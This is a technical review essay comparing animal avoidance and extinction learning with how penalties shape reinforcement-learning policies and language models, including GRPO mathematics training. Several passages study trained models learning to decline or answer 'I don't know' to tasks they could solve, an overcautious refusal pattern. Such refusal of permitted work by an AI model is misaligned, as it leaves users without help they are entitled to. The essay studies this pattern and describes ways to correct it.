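Clinicians use the term "safety behaviour" for things people do to protect themselves from a feared outcome. Someone who fears social occasions might rehearse every sentence before speaking, then credit the rehearsal when nothing goes wrong. Lovibond and colleagues (2009) produced a similar effect in the laboratory. Participants learned that a cue predicted a shock and that pressing a button would cancel it. During extinction, the cue came without a shock, but some participants could still press the button. When the button was later unavailable, they still expected a shock, while participants who had gone through extinction without the button expected one much less.

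Studies of rodents have also found that avoidance can weaken extinction, but *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024) found no such effect. In the experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, then heard a tone that ended with a shock. Some of the rats could avoid the shock by stepping onto a platform, but they could not press the lever from there. Each of these rats was paired with a rat that had no platform and received a shock whenever the first rat did. The two groups, of about 12 rats each, therefore experienced the same sequence of tones and shocks, but only one group could avoid the shocks.

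In the first experiment, the researchers removed the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. Freezing declined similarly in rats that had used the platform and rats that had never had one. In the second experiment, the avoiding rats kept the platform but used it significantly less after a single session, and their freezing declined about as fast as their partners'. By the third day, none of them spent more than half the tone on the platform at the start of the session. Under the usual account, keeping the platform should have protected their fear.

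A third experiment used only two days of extinction. Freezing fell significantly in the avoiding rats but not in their partners, an advantage the other experiments had not shown. A week after a further extinction session, fear had recovered about equally in both groups. Two of the 11 avoiding rats still spent more than half of the tone on the platform in at least one of the later tests. Only fairly large differences would show up reliably in groups of this size, so past avoidance could still have a small effect.

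The platform may have done so little harm because rats had to give up food to stay on it. This gives a rat a reason to step off, and if it does so during the tone, it discovers that no shock follows. A dog gives up very little by jumping in a shuttle box. López-Moraga and colleagues cite experiments in which people also avoided less, and extinguished more readily, when avoidance meant losing time or money. Penalizing abstention had a comparable effect on the language model in *Abstain-R1*, which then refused fewer answerable questions. The platform also differs from the shuttle box in that stepping onto it does not end the tone.

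The researchers used only male rats, and they cite another study of the platform task in which avoidance was harder to extinguish in females. They also consider evidence that some avoidance can be useful in therapy. In one sample of 2,606 patients receiving a form of exposure therapy, three in ten completed fewer than eight sessions, and clinicians attributed 45% of the dropouts to distress or avoidance. Patients allowed some safety behaviour early on may be more willing to continue. In the rats, however, a history of avoidance did not clearly help later extinction.

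Extinguishing a learned fear does not necessarily remove the avoidance. Campese and colleagues gave rats a shock every five seconds unless they crossed between two compartments, and each crossing gave them 30 seconds without shocks. The rats had separately learned to fear a tone. In a later test without scheduled shocks, they crossed an average of 4.37 times a minute while the tone played, compared with 2.81 for rats whose fear of the tone had been extinguished the day before. Both groups crossed at similar rates before the tone came on, so extinction had reduced the effect of the tone but not the basic habit of crossing.

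The timing of extinction also mattered. When the researchers extinguished fear of the tone before 15 sessions of avoidance training, the tone later increased crossing as much as if there had been no extinction. The delay and the many shocks during training may together have brought the fear back, although neither a one-week delay nor two shocks did so alone.

### What makes avoidance last

The strength of a shock greatly affects how long it suppresses a behaviour that an animal learned for a reward. Solomon summarises experiments on rats, cats and dogs with currents from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only attract attention or make the animal more active. Somewhat stronger ones stop the behaviour temporarily, and it then recovers completely. With still stronger shocks, the behaviour recovers only in part, and with the strongest it does not visibly recover. Shocks that increase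 gradually also tend to suppress behaviour less than shocks that are strong from the start.

These results seem to support the idea that harsh penalties leave lasting aversions, but the animal's alternatives can matter as much as the strength of the shock. In many experiments where punishment had only a temporary effect, a hungry animal had no way to get food without risking the shock. Solomon also describes an experiment in which Whiting and Mowrer first rewarded animals for taking one route to food, then punished them for it. Once the animals had stopped using that route, the experimenters opened a second rewarded route, and the animals never used the first again. Solomon concluded that even very mild punishment can have long-lasting effects when a good alternative exists.

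Puppies in Solomon's laboratory learned an avoidance that was both narrow and persistent. The researchers swatted them a few times with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. In what Solomon calls preliminary observations, the puppies ate pellets eagerly but would starve rather than eat horsemeat when it was the only food available.

Avoidance can also be specific to a place. Rats that had completely stopped running down an alley after shocks began to run again in a similar alley. Neal Miller and colleagues took this as evidence that a tendency to avoid weakens faster than a tendency to approach when the surroundings change. Solomon thought the comparison unfair, because the rats had learned a long sequence of movements to reach the food but no equally definite response to escape the shock. He predicted that both responses would spread to similar places to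 about the same extent if experimenters trained them in the same way.

The effect of longer training is less clear. In the platform task, other researchers found that about a quarter of rats kept avoiding through extinction after ten days of avoidance training, while none did after two days in the second experiment by López-Moraga and colleagues. The studies differed in other ways, so the extra training may not have caused the persistence. Some researchers believe that repeated avoidance becomes a habit that no longer depends on the outcome. But dogs in the shuttle box became extremely persistent after very few trials. Other dogs needed roughly 200 to 600 trials to learn to avoid a shock by lifting a paw, and Solomon reports that responses learned this slowly extinguished faster. The number of training trials is therefore a poor guide to persistence when comparing different responses.

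Avoidance is easier to extinguish if it worked only some of the time than if it always worked. In an experiment that Dymond reviews, people whose avoidance response had always prevented a shock kept using it longest during extinction, followed by those whose response had sometimes worked and then those whose response had never worked. This makes sense if participants are trying to work out whether the danger has gone. People whose button press had always worked would expect no shocks while they kept pressing, even if the danger remained. But if pressing had prevented only half of the shocks, ten trials in a row without one would happen about once in a thousand times while the danger remained.

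Intermittent shocks can also have the opposite effect and prolong a rewarded action. Solomon describes an experiment in which animals got used to receiving shocks together with rewards. After the rewards stopped, shocks made them keep responding for longer, perhaps because shocks had become a sign that a reward was coming. The effect of punishment therefore depends on the history of the response as well as the rate of punishment.

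### Learned helplessness

Painful experience can also make an animal stop trying to protect itself. In *Failure to escape traumatic shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested three groups of eight dogs. The first group received shocks in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a dog in the first but could not control them. The third group received no shocks at this stage. A day later, all the dogs went into a shuttle box, where they could end or prevent a shock by jumping a barrier.

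Six of the eight dogs that had no control over the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that could end those shocks failed that often, although they had received just as many. The lack of control must therefore have caused the difference. In a second experiment, dogs that had learned to escape in the shuttle box before receiving uncontrollable shocks could still escape afterwards.

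Seligman and Maier originally thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they reversed this explanation. Drawing on nearly fifty years of research, much of it on the brains of rats, they concluded that passivity is an unlearned, default response to prolonged harm, driven by serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. An animal instead learns that it has control, and circuits in the front of the brain then inhibit the passive response. The revised theory also explains how earlier experience of control can protect an animal from the effects of later uncontrollable shocks.

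Helplessness and avoidance are easy to confuse because both can leave an animal doing nothing when acting would help. But a rat that stays at the start of an alley has learned something correct about that alley, and staying there protects it. A helpless dog endures a shock it could escape. Its passivity also spread from the harness to the shuttle box, a different apparatus that required a different response. An aversion limited to one family of tasks would therefore look more like avoidance, while an effect like helplessness should also appear on tasks that never carried a penalty. Schulz's comparison of twin language models is the experiment on trained policies closest in design to the helplessness studies. It found little or no harm from a lack of control, but most of its rewards were not punishments.

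Though helplessness differs from avoidance, in both cases animals may need outside help to discover that conditions have changed. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) found that removing the barrier and calling helpless dogs to the safe side did not restore reliable escape. They then pulled the dogs across on leashes during the shocks. After enough of these forced escapes, the dogs began to cross by themselves.

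## How far the comparison with animals holds

Forcing the helpless dogs to escape helped them in much the same way that rewarded attempts helped the policy in the attempt-or-decline model. The resemblance could be superficial, but psychologists have written some theories of conditioning as update rules similar to those that train policies. The equations can show which parts of the comparison hold for any learner that follows such rules and which depend on an animal's body and brain.

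### Unlearning and safety signals

The best-known rule comes from a model that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. An animal predicts a shock by adding up the weights of the cues it perceives, then adjusts those weights in proportion to its error. In the version that Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use, the weight of every cue i that is present changes as follows:

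w_i ← w_i + λ(y − ŷ).

Here λ is the learning rate, and y is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 otherwise. The prediction ŷ is the sum of the weights of the cues present, or 0 if that sum is negative.

Suppose a tone is the only cue and conditioning has raised its weight to 1. With λ = 0.3, successive tones without shocks lower the weight to 0.7, 0.49, 0.34, and eventually almost to zero. Because none of the old association survives, this version of the model cannot explain why extinguished fear returns, and many researchers have dismissed the model for that reason.

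Paskewitz and colleagues point out that the original model also included a cue for the surroundings. Suppose extinction takes place in a new chamber, whose weight starts at zero. The tone and the chamber are present together, so each error lowers both weights by the same amount, until the tone's weight is 0.5 and the chamber's is −0.5. The prediction is then zero, so learning stops. The animal no longer shows fear, but half of the association remains because the chamber has become a safety signal.

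In a third chamber with a weight of zero, the tone would again predict 0.5, which is renewal. Two shocks in the extinction chamber without the tone would raise that chamber's weight to −0.2 and then to 0.1. The tone would then predict 0.6 there, which is reinstatement. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative weights fade over time but positive ones do not. If the chamber's weight after extinction shrinks by 0.2% at each time step, it is about −0.07 after 1,000 steps, and the prediction recovers to 0.43. They cite an experiment in which a safety signal reduced fear less after 35 days than after one, while fear of the danger cue stayed the same.

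The revised model predicts that presenting three feared cues together during extinction should protect against relapse better than presenting two, but one experiment found the opposite. It also predicts less spontaneous recovery outside the extinction chamber than inside it, a prediction that, as far as Paskewitz and colleagues knew, nobody had tested.

The same arithmetic can apply to a policy. In the attempt-or-decline model, the penalty lowered the preference for attempting the task to −6.89. Suppose this preference is the sum of a weight for the task and a weight for the prompt's wording, and that the penalty changed only the first. If a developer retrains the policy under one new wording until it attempts the task half the time, each weight rises by about 3.45. Under any other new wording, the preference is still −3.45, and the policy attempts the task only 3% of the time.

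Retraining under several wordings would reduce renewal. In the calculation, retraining with a second wording raises the attempt rate under a new wording to 15%, and adding a third raises it to 30%. Paskewitz and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why extinction in several chambers reduces renewal in animals. But a real network does not store a task and a prompt as two separate numbers, so the calculation shows only how renewal could arise in a policy, and not how large it would be.

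### Why avoidance can outlast fear

Two-factor theory held that an animal jumps because it is afraid, so jumping should stop when the fear fades. An actor-critic agent splits learning in a similar way but does not lead to the same conclusion. As *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* explains, the critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor uses the critic's predictions to learn which response to choose. The learning signal for both is the prediction error,

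δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the immediate reward and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. A discount factor would reduce V(next) slightly.

Suppose a shock counts as −1 and the critic has learned to give a warning light a value of −1. If the agent jumps to a safe place with a value of 0, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1. The actor becomes more likely to jump, although nothing pleasant has happened. The same error raises the light's value, which is close to zero after enough successful jumps. Further jumps then produce almost no error, so the actor's preference for jumping stops growing but does not fall. The agent therefore keeps jumping after the light has lost the negative value that corresponds to fear. This fits an early objection to two-factor theory, that the strength of avoidance does not match the amount of visible fear (*Chapter 10 Summary*, Oxford University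 Press's guide to a psychology textbook).

Staying put can produce a negative prediction error even after the shocks have stopped. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which the light starts a sequence of six states and a shock comes in the last. An agent that always jumps from the first state never revisits the later ones, so their values remain negative. If it hesitates, it moves from a state with a value near 0 to one with a value near −1. The resulting error of about −1 discourages staying, although no shock has come. In Solomon and Wynne's dogs, one slow response similarly led to quick jumps on the next few trials.

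These lapses also slowly undo the avoidance. Each time the agent reaches a later state without a shock, that state's value rises a little, so the agent jumps later and later and eventually stops. In a rodent experiment that Moutoussis and colleagues reproduce, animals went on avoiding for many trials without shocks, but after 270 trials they waited past the time when the shock used to come. When the researchers temporarily removed the option to jump from the simulation, the agent passed through all six states safely. This had to raise the states' values only enough for the agent to go on learning from its own choices.

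Moutoussis and colleagues also argue that avoidance can preserve a false belief in danger but cannot strengthen it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a situation is safe, and that a dangerous one would cause harm half the time. After one harmless visit, their estimate of the chance that it is safe should rise to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 18%. Avoiding the situation provides no evidence either way. Anxiety disorders that grow worse without any harm must therefore have another cause, and Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that patients may treat harmless events as near misses.

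This limit does not apply to every training algorithm. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, a policy can become more and more likely to decline without holding any belief about danger.

The language model in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment had no critic, but the average reward of each group of eight responses had a similar effect. A wrong answer could lower the average and so give "I don't know" a positive advantage. Once all eight responses are "I don't know", every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer change the policy. But the average doesn't depend on earlier groups, so if the model later makes one correct attempt for a reward of 1, that attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the seven abstentions has one of −0.125. An agent with outdated value estimates may instead learn to avoid an attempt before it sees the result.

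### When a learner infers a new situation

Latent-cause models offer another explanation for why the old association survives. In these models, an animal groups its experiences by the hidden situation, or latent cause, that seems to have produced them, and learns about each situation separately. If shocks suddenly stop, the animal may infer that it is in a new, safe situation, so what it learned about the dangerous one stays unchanged and can affect its behaviour again later.

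A simplified calculation shows why the change would need to be abrupt. Suppose tones bring shocks 80% of the time in the dangerous situation and 5% of the time in a safe one. Three tones without a shock are about 107 times more likely in the safe situation (0.95³ against 0.2³). Even a rat that initially gave the safe situation a 10% chance would then give it 92%. But if shocks follow the first and third tones, the three trials are about 54 times more likely in the dangerous situation, assuming a single situation produced all three. The rat would then keep learning about the dangerous situation as the shocks became rarer.

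Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. They gave rats three pairings of a tone and a foot-shock, then played 24 more tones the next day. One group received no further shocks. A gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A reverse group received them on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

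Some rats (15 or 16 per group) were tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. Others (8 to 12 per group) received two shocks without the tone and were tested for reinstatement the next day. The table gives the average share of the tone's duration that rats spent freezing, at the end of extinction and at the later test.

| Group | Spontaneous recovery | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks during extinction | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
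| Shocks becoming rarer | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Shocks becoming more frequent | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

In both experiments, the gradual group had significantly less return of fear than the other two groups. The reverse group had received the same number of shocks as the gradual group, so the difference must come from the timing of the shocks. However, the gradual group's advantage appeared only later. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one rat from the analysis and reported that, a day after extinction, freezing had increased in both groups that received shocks but not in the group that received none. The main result did not change.

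*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original model behind the experiment could not explain the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. If each situation has a fixed chance of shock, and an animal estimates it from the proportion of trials with shocks, two schedules with equal numbers of shocks lead to the same estimate. Song and colleagues changed the model so that recent trials counted for more and situations became less likely to recur the longer they had been inactive. They also assumed that rats settle on a single explanation between sessions and tend to repeat their last response.

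With all four assumptions, the new model predicted the correct order of the groups. But Song and colleagues had adjusted it to match these data, and it still predicted no overall increase in fear in the reverse group. The model is therefore a possible explanation of the experiment rather than an independent test of the theory.

Later experiments give the effect some support, though with only eight rats per group. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, gradually weakened the shocks instead of making them rarer. They conditioned rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamperes, then used 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days before presenting the tone alone. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats given ordinary extinction (p = 0.043). In a second experiment, the difference in spontaneous recovery was not significant, but the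 difference in reinstatement was (p = 0.033). In a further experiment, the benefit depended on weakening the shocks progressively, not just on receiving weaker ones.

The evidence from people is weaker. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) gave 31 participants either ordinary or gradual extinction, with blasts of air instead of shocks. According to Song and colleagues, gradual extinction reduced the return of startle responses but did not affect participants' expectations or skin responses. A test of renewal in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* was inconclusive because the gradual group's responses never extinguished.

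Even a reliable benefit would not prove that animals infer hidden situations, because Paskewitz and colleagues reproduced the 2013 result with a Rescorla-Wagner model that includes attention. In their simulation, occasional early shocks keep attention on the tone, so unlearning reduces the tone's weight more and the surroundings become less of a safety signal.

Gradually phasing out a penalty would not necessarily help a trained policy. In the attempt-or-decline model, recovery depends on the total penalty. Lowering the penalty steadily from 10 to zero over 20 units of training time, rather than ending it at once, would add 100 units to the 1,000 needed for recovery. A standard policy also cannot infer from its rewards that its situation has changed, because rewards change its weights but are not part of its input. An agent that remembers recent rewards could do so, as could a language model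 with feedback earlier in its conversation. Other policies could distinguish penalised from corrective training only if their input differed between the two.

### Extinction and renewal in a trained network

*Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that a deep reinforcement learning agent can produce both effects without a separate signal for context. The value-based agent saw a virtual maze through a camera and had to reach a goal by a short route. It lost 1 point for each step, gained 1 for reaching the goal, and lost 20 for entering a shock zone. It trained first under red lights with the shock penalty, then under white lights without it, and then returned to red lights, still without the penalty.

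The agents first learned to avoid the zone on about 80% of trials. They kept avoiding it when the penalty ended and the lights changed to white, but by the end of training under white lights they were taking the short route through it. When the red lights came back, avoidance rose sharply, then faded as the agents learned that the zone was now safe under red lights too.

This renewal depended on the size of the replay buffer. Agents that could store 5,000 experiences showed it, but agents that could store only 150 extinguished faster and did not. The larger buffer still held penalised experiences from the red-lit maze during extinction, so the network had to keep the two contexts apart. With the small buffer, new training overwrote the old behaviour. Walther and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity in a simpler maze and found that the later layers developed distinct responses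 to the two contexts only during extinction.

The agent with the larger buffer therefore kept learning from old penalties after the experimenters had switched them off. An on-policy learner discards its old data, so it would be more like the agent with the small buffer. It could still show renewal if some of the corrective learning applied only to the new context, as in the calculation with prompt wordings.

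Extinction and renewal also depended on exploration. Walther and colleagues normally made the agents choose at random 30% of the time. With much less exploration, agents kept to the route they had learned under the penalty, so their avoidance barely extinguished and there was little to renew. This is close to a lasting aversion, because the penalty had gone and a shorter route was available. However, the experiment had no matched agents that had never received the penalty.

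Renewal can occur without punishment. In the simpler maze, the agents learned to turn left for a large reward, stopped preferring that side in a second context after the extra reward ended, and preferred it again when they returned to the first context. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal after both rewarding and aversive training. Seeing a policy start declining a task again under an old prompt would therefore not be enough to show that a penalty has a special lasting effect.

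### Where the correspondences break

The models suggest a counterpart in policy training for each main part of an avoidance experiment, but every match has limits.

| Animals | Trained policies | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and surroundings | Features of the task and prompt | A developer can repeat an input exactly, but an animal's internal state changes between tests |
| Shock | Penalty | A shock is painful in itself, but a penalty works through its difference from the baseline |
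| Avoidance | Declining | A policy can learn to decline without storing any prediction of harm |
| Extinction | Corrective training | Corrective updates can overwrite the weights behind the old behaviour |
| Response prevention | Forced attempts | A developer can supply any action, including a successful one |

Time has no direct counterpart in learned policies. If a developer freezes a policy's weights, the same input gives the same probabilities a year later, so spontaneous recovery cannot occur. The policy could start declining again only if the input changed or training resumed. In the revised Rescorla-Wagner model, recovery requires the safety signal to fade faster than the fear. The common practice of shrinking all weights slightly during training would not by itself reproduce this. If a weight of 0.5 for the tone and one of −0.5 for the chamber shrink at the same rate, their sum stays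 at zero.

In the usual account of extinction in animals, the old memory survives. Overwriting is more likely in a network than this account would suggest, because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks and contexts. Corrective training may therefore change the weights that produced the avoidance, as it did in Walther and colleagues' agents with small buffers. It could also damage other behaviour that depends on those weights.

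Developers have far more control over a policy's experience than experimenters have over an animal's. A glass barrier in a shuttle box can keep a dog in place, but it cannot make the dog perform a complicated task correctly. A developer can return to a copy of a language model saved before the penalty, or train the model on successful answers it would almost never produce. Such forced attempts can correct a lack of skill as well as a lack of samples. This makes them more powerful than response prevention, but it also makes it harder to tell why a policy recovered.

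The comparison is strongest where it depends only on the structure of the learning problem. A dog or a policy that learns only from its own choices can miss a change in something it avoids. If it responds to its surroundings, it can also apply a correction in one context but not in another. These similarities give developers good reason to make the policy attempt tasks it avoids, then restore the option to decline, and to test it under the original prompts as well as the corrective ones.

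Similarities between animals and trained policies do not show that brains and networks store or change avoidance in the same way. Walther and colleagues compare their replay buffer to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Their model predicts that damage to the hippocampus after extinction should not affect renewal, but several experiments found that it reduced renewal. They suggest that the damage may have disrupted later storage of the memories, which their model does not represent. Some animal findings may depend on the biology of pain and memory, such as the strength of shock needed to suppress a behaviour permanently or the three weeks before rats' fear returned. These findings therefore give no estimate of how large a penalty must be in a trained policy, or how long its effects would last.

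## Language models trained by penalising wrong answers

Many developers now train language models on mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 or −1 if it is wrong. A single training run can penalise many thousands of wrong answers to similar problems, so it is a good place to look for aversions. But these checkers usually have no separate reward for abstaining, so "I don't know" is scored as wrong.

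### How a penalty moves probability

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this training. The baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment. GRPO then divides each answer's difference from this average by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) show that if a share p of the answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)).

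When two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. When six are right, the values are 0.58 and −1.73, so a mistake counts for more on a problem that the model usually solves. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO also cancels the size of the penalty. If only two rewards are possible, a wrong answer has the same advantage whether it earns 0, −1 or −100. The size matters only if a third outcome, such as abstaining, has its own reward.

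A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole answer. At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible token. The softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two options, turns these scores into probabilities. If training could adjust each score separately, an update with learning rate η would change the score of the chosen token y by ηA(1 − π_y) and the score of every other token v by −ηAπ_v, where A is the advantage and π is a token's probability before the update. A negative advantage therefore lowers the chosen token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its probability.

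For example, suppose a model is about to write the answer to a problem whose right answer is 12. The table shows its probabilities before and after one update with ηA = −1 in two separate cases, one where it wrote 10, a likely wrong answer, and one where it wrote 90, an unlikely one.

| Token | Before | After a penalty on 10 | After a penalty on 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 60.0% | 43.9% | 68.3% |
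| 12 (right) | 30.0% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| 14 (wrong) | 9.0% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| 90 (wrong) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Penalising 10 helps the right answer, 12, but penalising 90 harms it. The token 90 had a probability of only 1%, so penalising it could free little probability for other tokens. The penalty also raised the score of 10 by 0.6 and the score of 12 by only 0.3, so most of the probability that 10 gained came from 12.

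For small updates, an alternative v gains probability only if π_v is greater than S − π_y, where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities. S is also the chance that two samples from the model match, and here it is about 0.46. When the penalised token is 10, the threshold S − π_y is negative, so every alternative gains. When the penalised token is 90, the threshold is about 0.45, so only 10 gains.

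### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of rewards and penalties by training some models only on their own right answers, with a reward of 1, and others only on their own wrong answers, with a reward of −1. The models wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset.

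The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had already specialised in mathematics. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers was right. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 / pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 / pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 / pass@256 |
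|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

The penalised model became almost as accurate as the GRPO model without training on any right answers. It also solved at least as many problems in 256 attempts as the untrained model, while the model trained only on right answers solved fewer on all three tests. On AIME 2025, the penalised model solved only two more of the 30 problems than the untrained model.

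The same contrast appeared in the models' entropy, which measures how widely they spread probability across possible outputs. Entropy stayed close to its original level under penalties alone, fell quickly under rewards alone, and was in between under GRPO.

This difference is surprising. Training only on right answers amounts to giving rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, while training only on wrong answers amounts to giving rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, which does not change the average policy gradient if every update uses fresh samples and ignores answer length. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from the effect of individual samples, as in the bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues. Rewards alone act like a low baseline, which makes a policy commit early, and penalties alone act like a high baseline.

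Penalties also revealed an ability that the second model, Qwen3-4B, already had. This model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. With the mode on, its pass@1 on MATH was 94.5%. With the mode off, training with penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training only on right answers did not improve the score, perhaps because this reinforced the way the model was already answering.

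Zhu and colleagues found that training with penalties alone helped at first, but performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Keeping the rewards for right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. This mixture also gave the best pass@256 on AIME 2025, at 56.7%.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (December 2025) tested three models and found that the benefits of penalising wrong answers depended heavily on the starting model. Penalties alone raised the training reward of a mathematical Qwen2.5 model, but less than training on both right and wrong answers did. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model began to write garbled text. A third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse. Rewards alone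 also harmed this third model, and they made Qwen3-8B-Base guess answers without working them out.

Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of rewards and penalties on the Qwen2.5 model. The ratio between the weights mattered much more than their absolute size. Doubling the rewards had a similar effect to halving the penalties, and the best validation results came from weighting penalties twice as heavily as rewards. Increasing the relative penalty helped up to a point, but then slowed learning.

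### Penalties on unlikely answers

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls what happened to the right answer after 90 was penalised the "squeezing effect". Penalising an already unlikely response moves probability to the most likely response, whether or not that response is good. Other responses lose probability even though they were never penalised.

The effect can be large in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The pairs often come from people or other models, so the rejected response may be one the model would almost never write. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small model this way. The average log-probability (natural log) of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of the preferred responses also fell, by 11.90, which makes a typical preferred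 response about 150,000 times less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

DPO rewards this because its objective depends only on the gap between the two responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same problem in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability.

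On-policy training is less prone to squeezing, because a model rarely samples its least likely responses. But a long answer usually includes some tokens that were unlikely when sampled, and GRPO penalises these along with the rest if the final answer is wrong. Zhu and colleagues' mathematical analysis multiplies each update by the penalised token's probability, which would make penalties on unlikely tokens almost harmless. However, the objective they used in training divides by nearly the same probability, which largely removes this protection.

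Tang and colleagues tested whether a token's probability changes the effect of penalising it. In wrong answers, they increased the penalty on either the most likely or the least likely fifth of the tokens. Heavier penalties on likely tokens raised the model's entropy, widening its range of choices, while heavier penalties on unlikely tokens narrowed it, as the softmax example predicts.

In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing also limits what GRPO can discover. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and measured its pass@128 on competition problems every 100 steps. More training did not steadily increase the number of problems it could solve. This result is consistent with squeezing, but rewards also cause narrowing, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

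### Penalties on nearly right answers

Penalising wrong answers can also suppress right answers that share steps with them. In what Deng, Ren and colleagues call lazy likelihood displacement, the probability of right answers rises very little, or even falls, during training that should increase it.

To measure it, they took each problem with both right and wrong answers among its eight samples, made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, and recorded how the probability of the right answers changed. They then restored the original model and repeated the update without penalising the wrong answers. On many problems, the right answers gained several times as much probability without the penalties, but on some they gained less, so the penalties were not always harmful.

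In the worst cases, the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The model listed all the primes correctly but left out 29 when selecting the odd ones, so it answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token equally, including the correct list that a right answer would need. In other cases, the model had the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format.

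Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics tests after ordinary GRPO, but 39.8% when trained with no penalties at all. Deng and colleagues achieved a slightly higher average, 41.9%, by reducing the penalty only on tokens in wrong answers that played much the same role as tokens in right ones.

The same problem can ruin a model that uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) examines models that answer questions with the help of a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct responses stayed level at first while rewards rose, declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, and then fell sharply. The gradients became very large, the model wrote nonsense and its reward collapsed. All four models in a comparison, each with three or seven billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO.

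By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a search in a right answer. In these cases, the model had found useful information but failed to use it, and the penalty for the final mistake also applied to the search. As the model became less certain of these actions, further penalties had more effect on them, so the decline sped up.

In these search experiments, Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for lowering the probability of actions from responses that were at least as good as their group's average. A very weak penalty only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, but a stronger one kept training stable. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score rose to 0.480, from a best of 0.350 before collapse, so ordinary training had not reached the limit of what the model could learn.

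### Interference between problems

Training on one problem can also change a model's answers to another. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) approximate this influence for a small update. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the change in the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ is

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ ηKA,

where A is the advantage of y and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the network's weights. If K is positive, penalising y also makes y′ less likely. If K is negative, rewarding y has that effect. The influence can therefore spread harm between tasks through either penalties or rewards.

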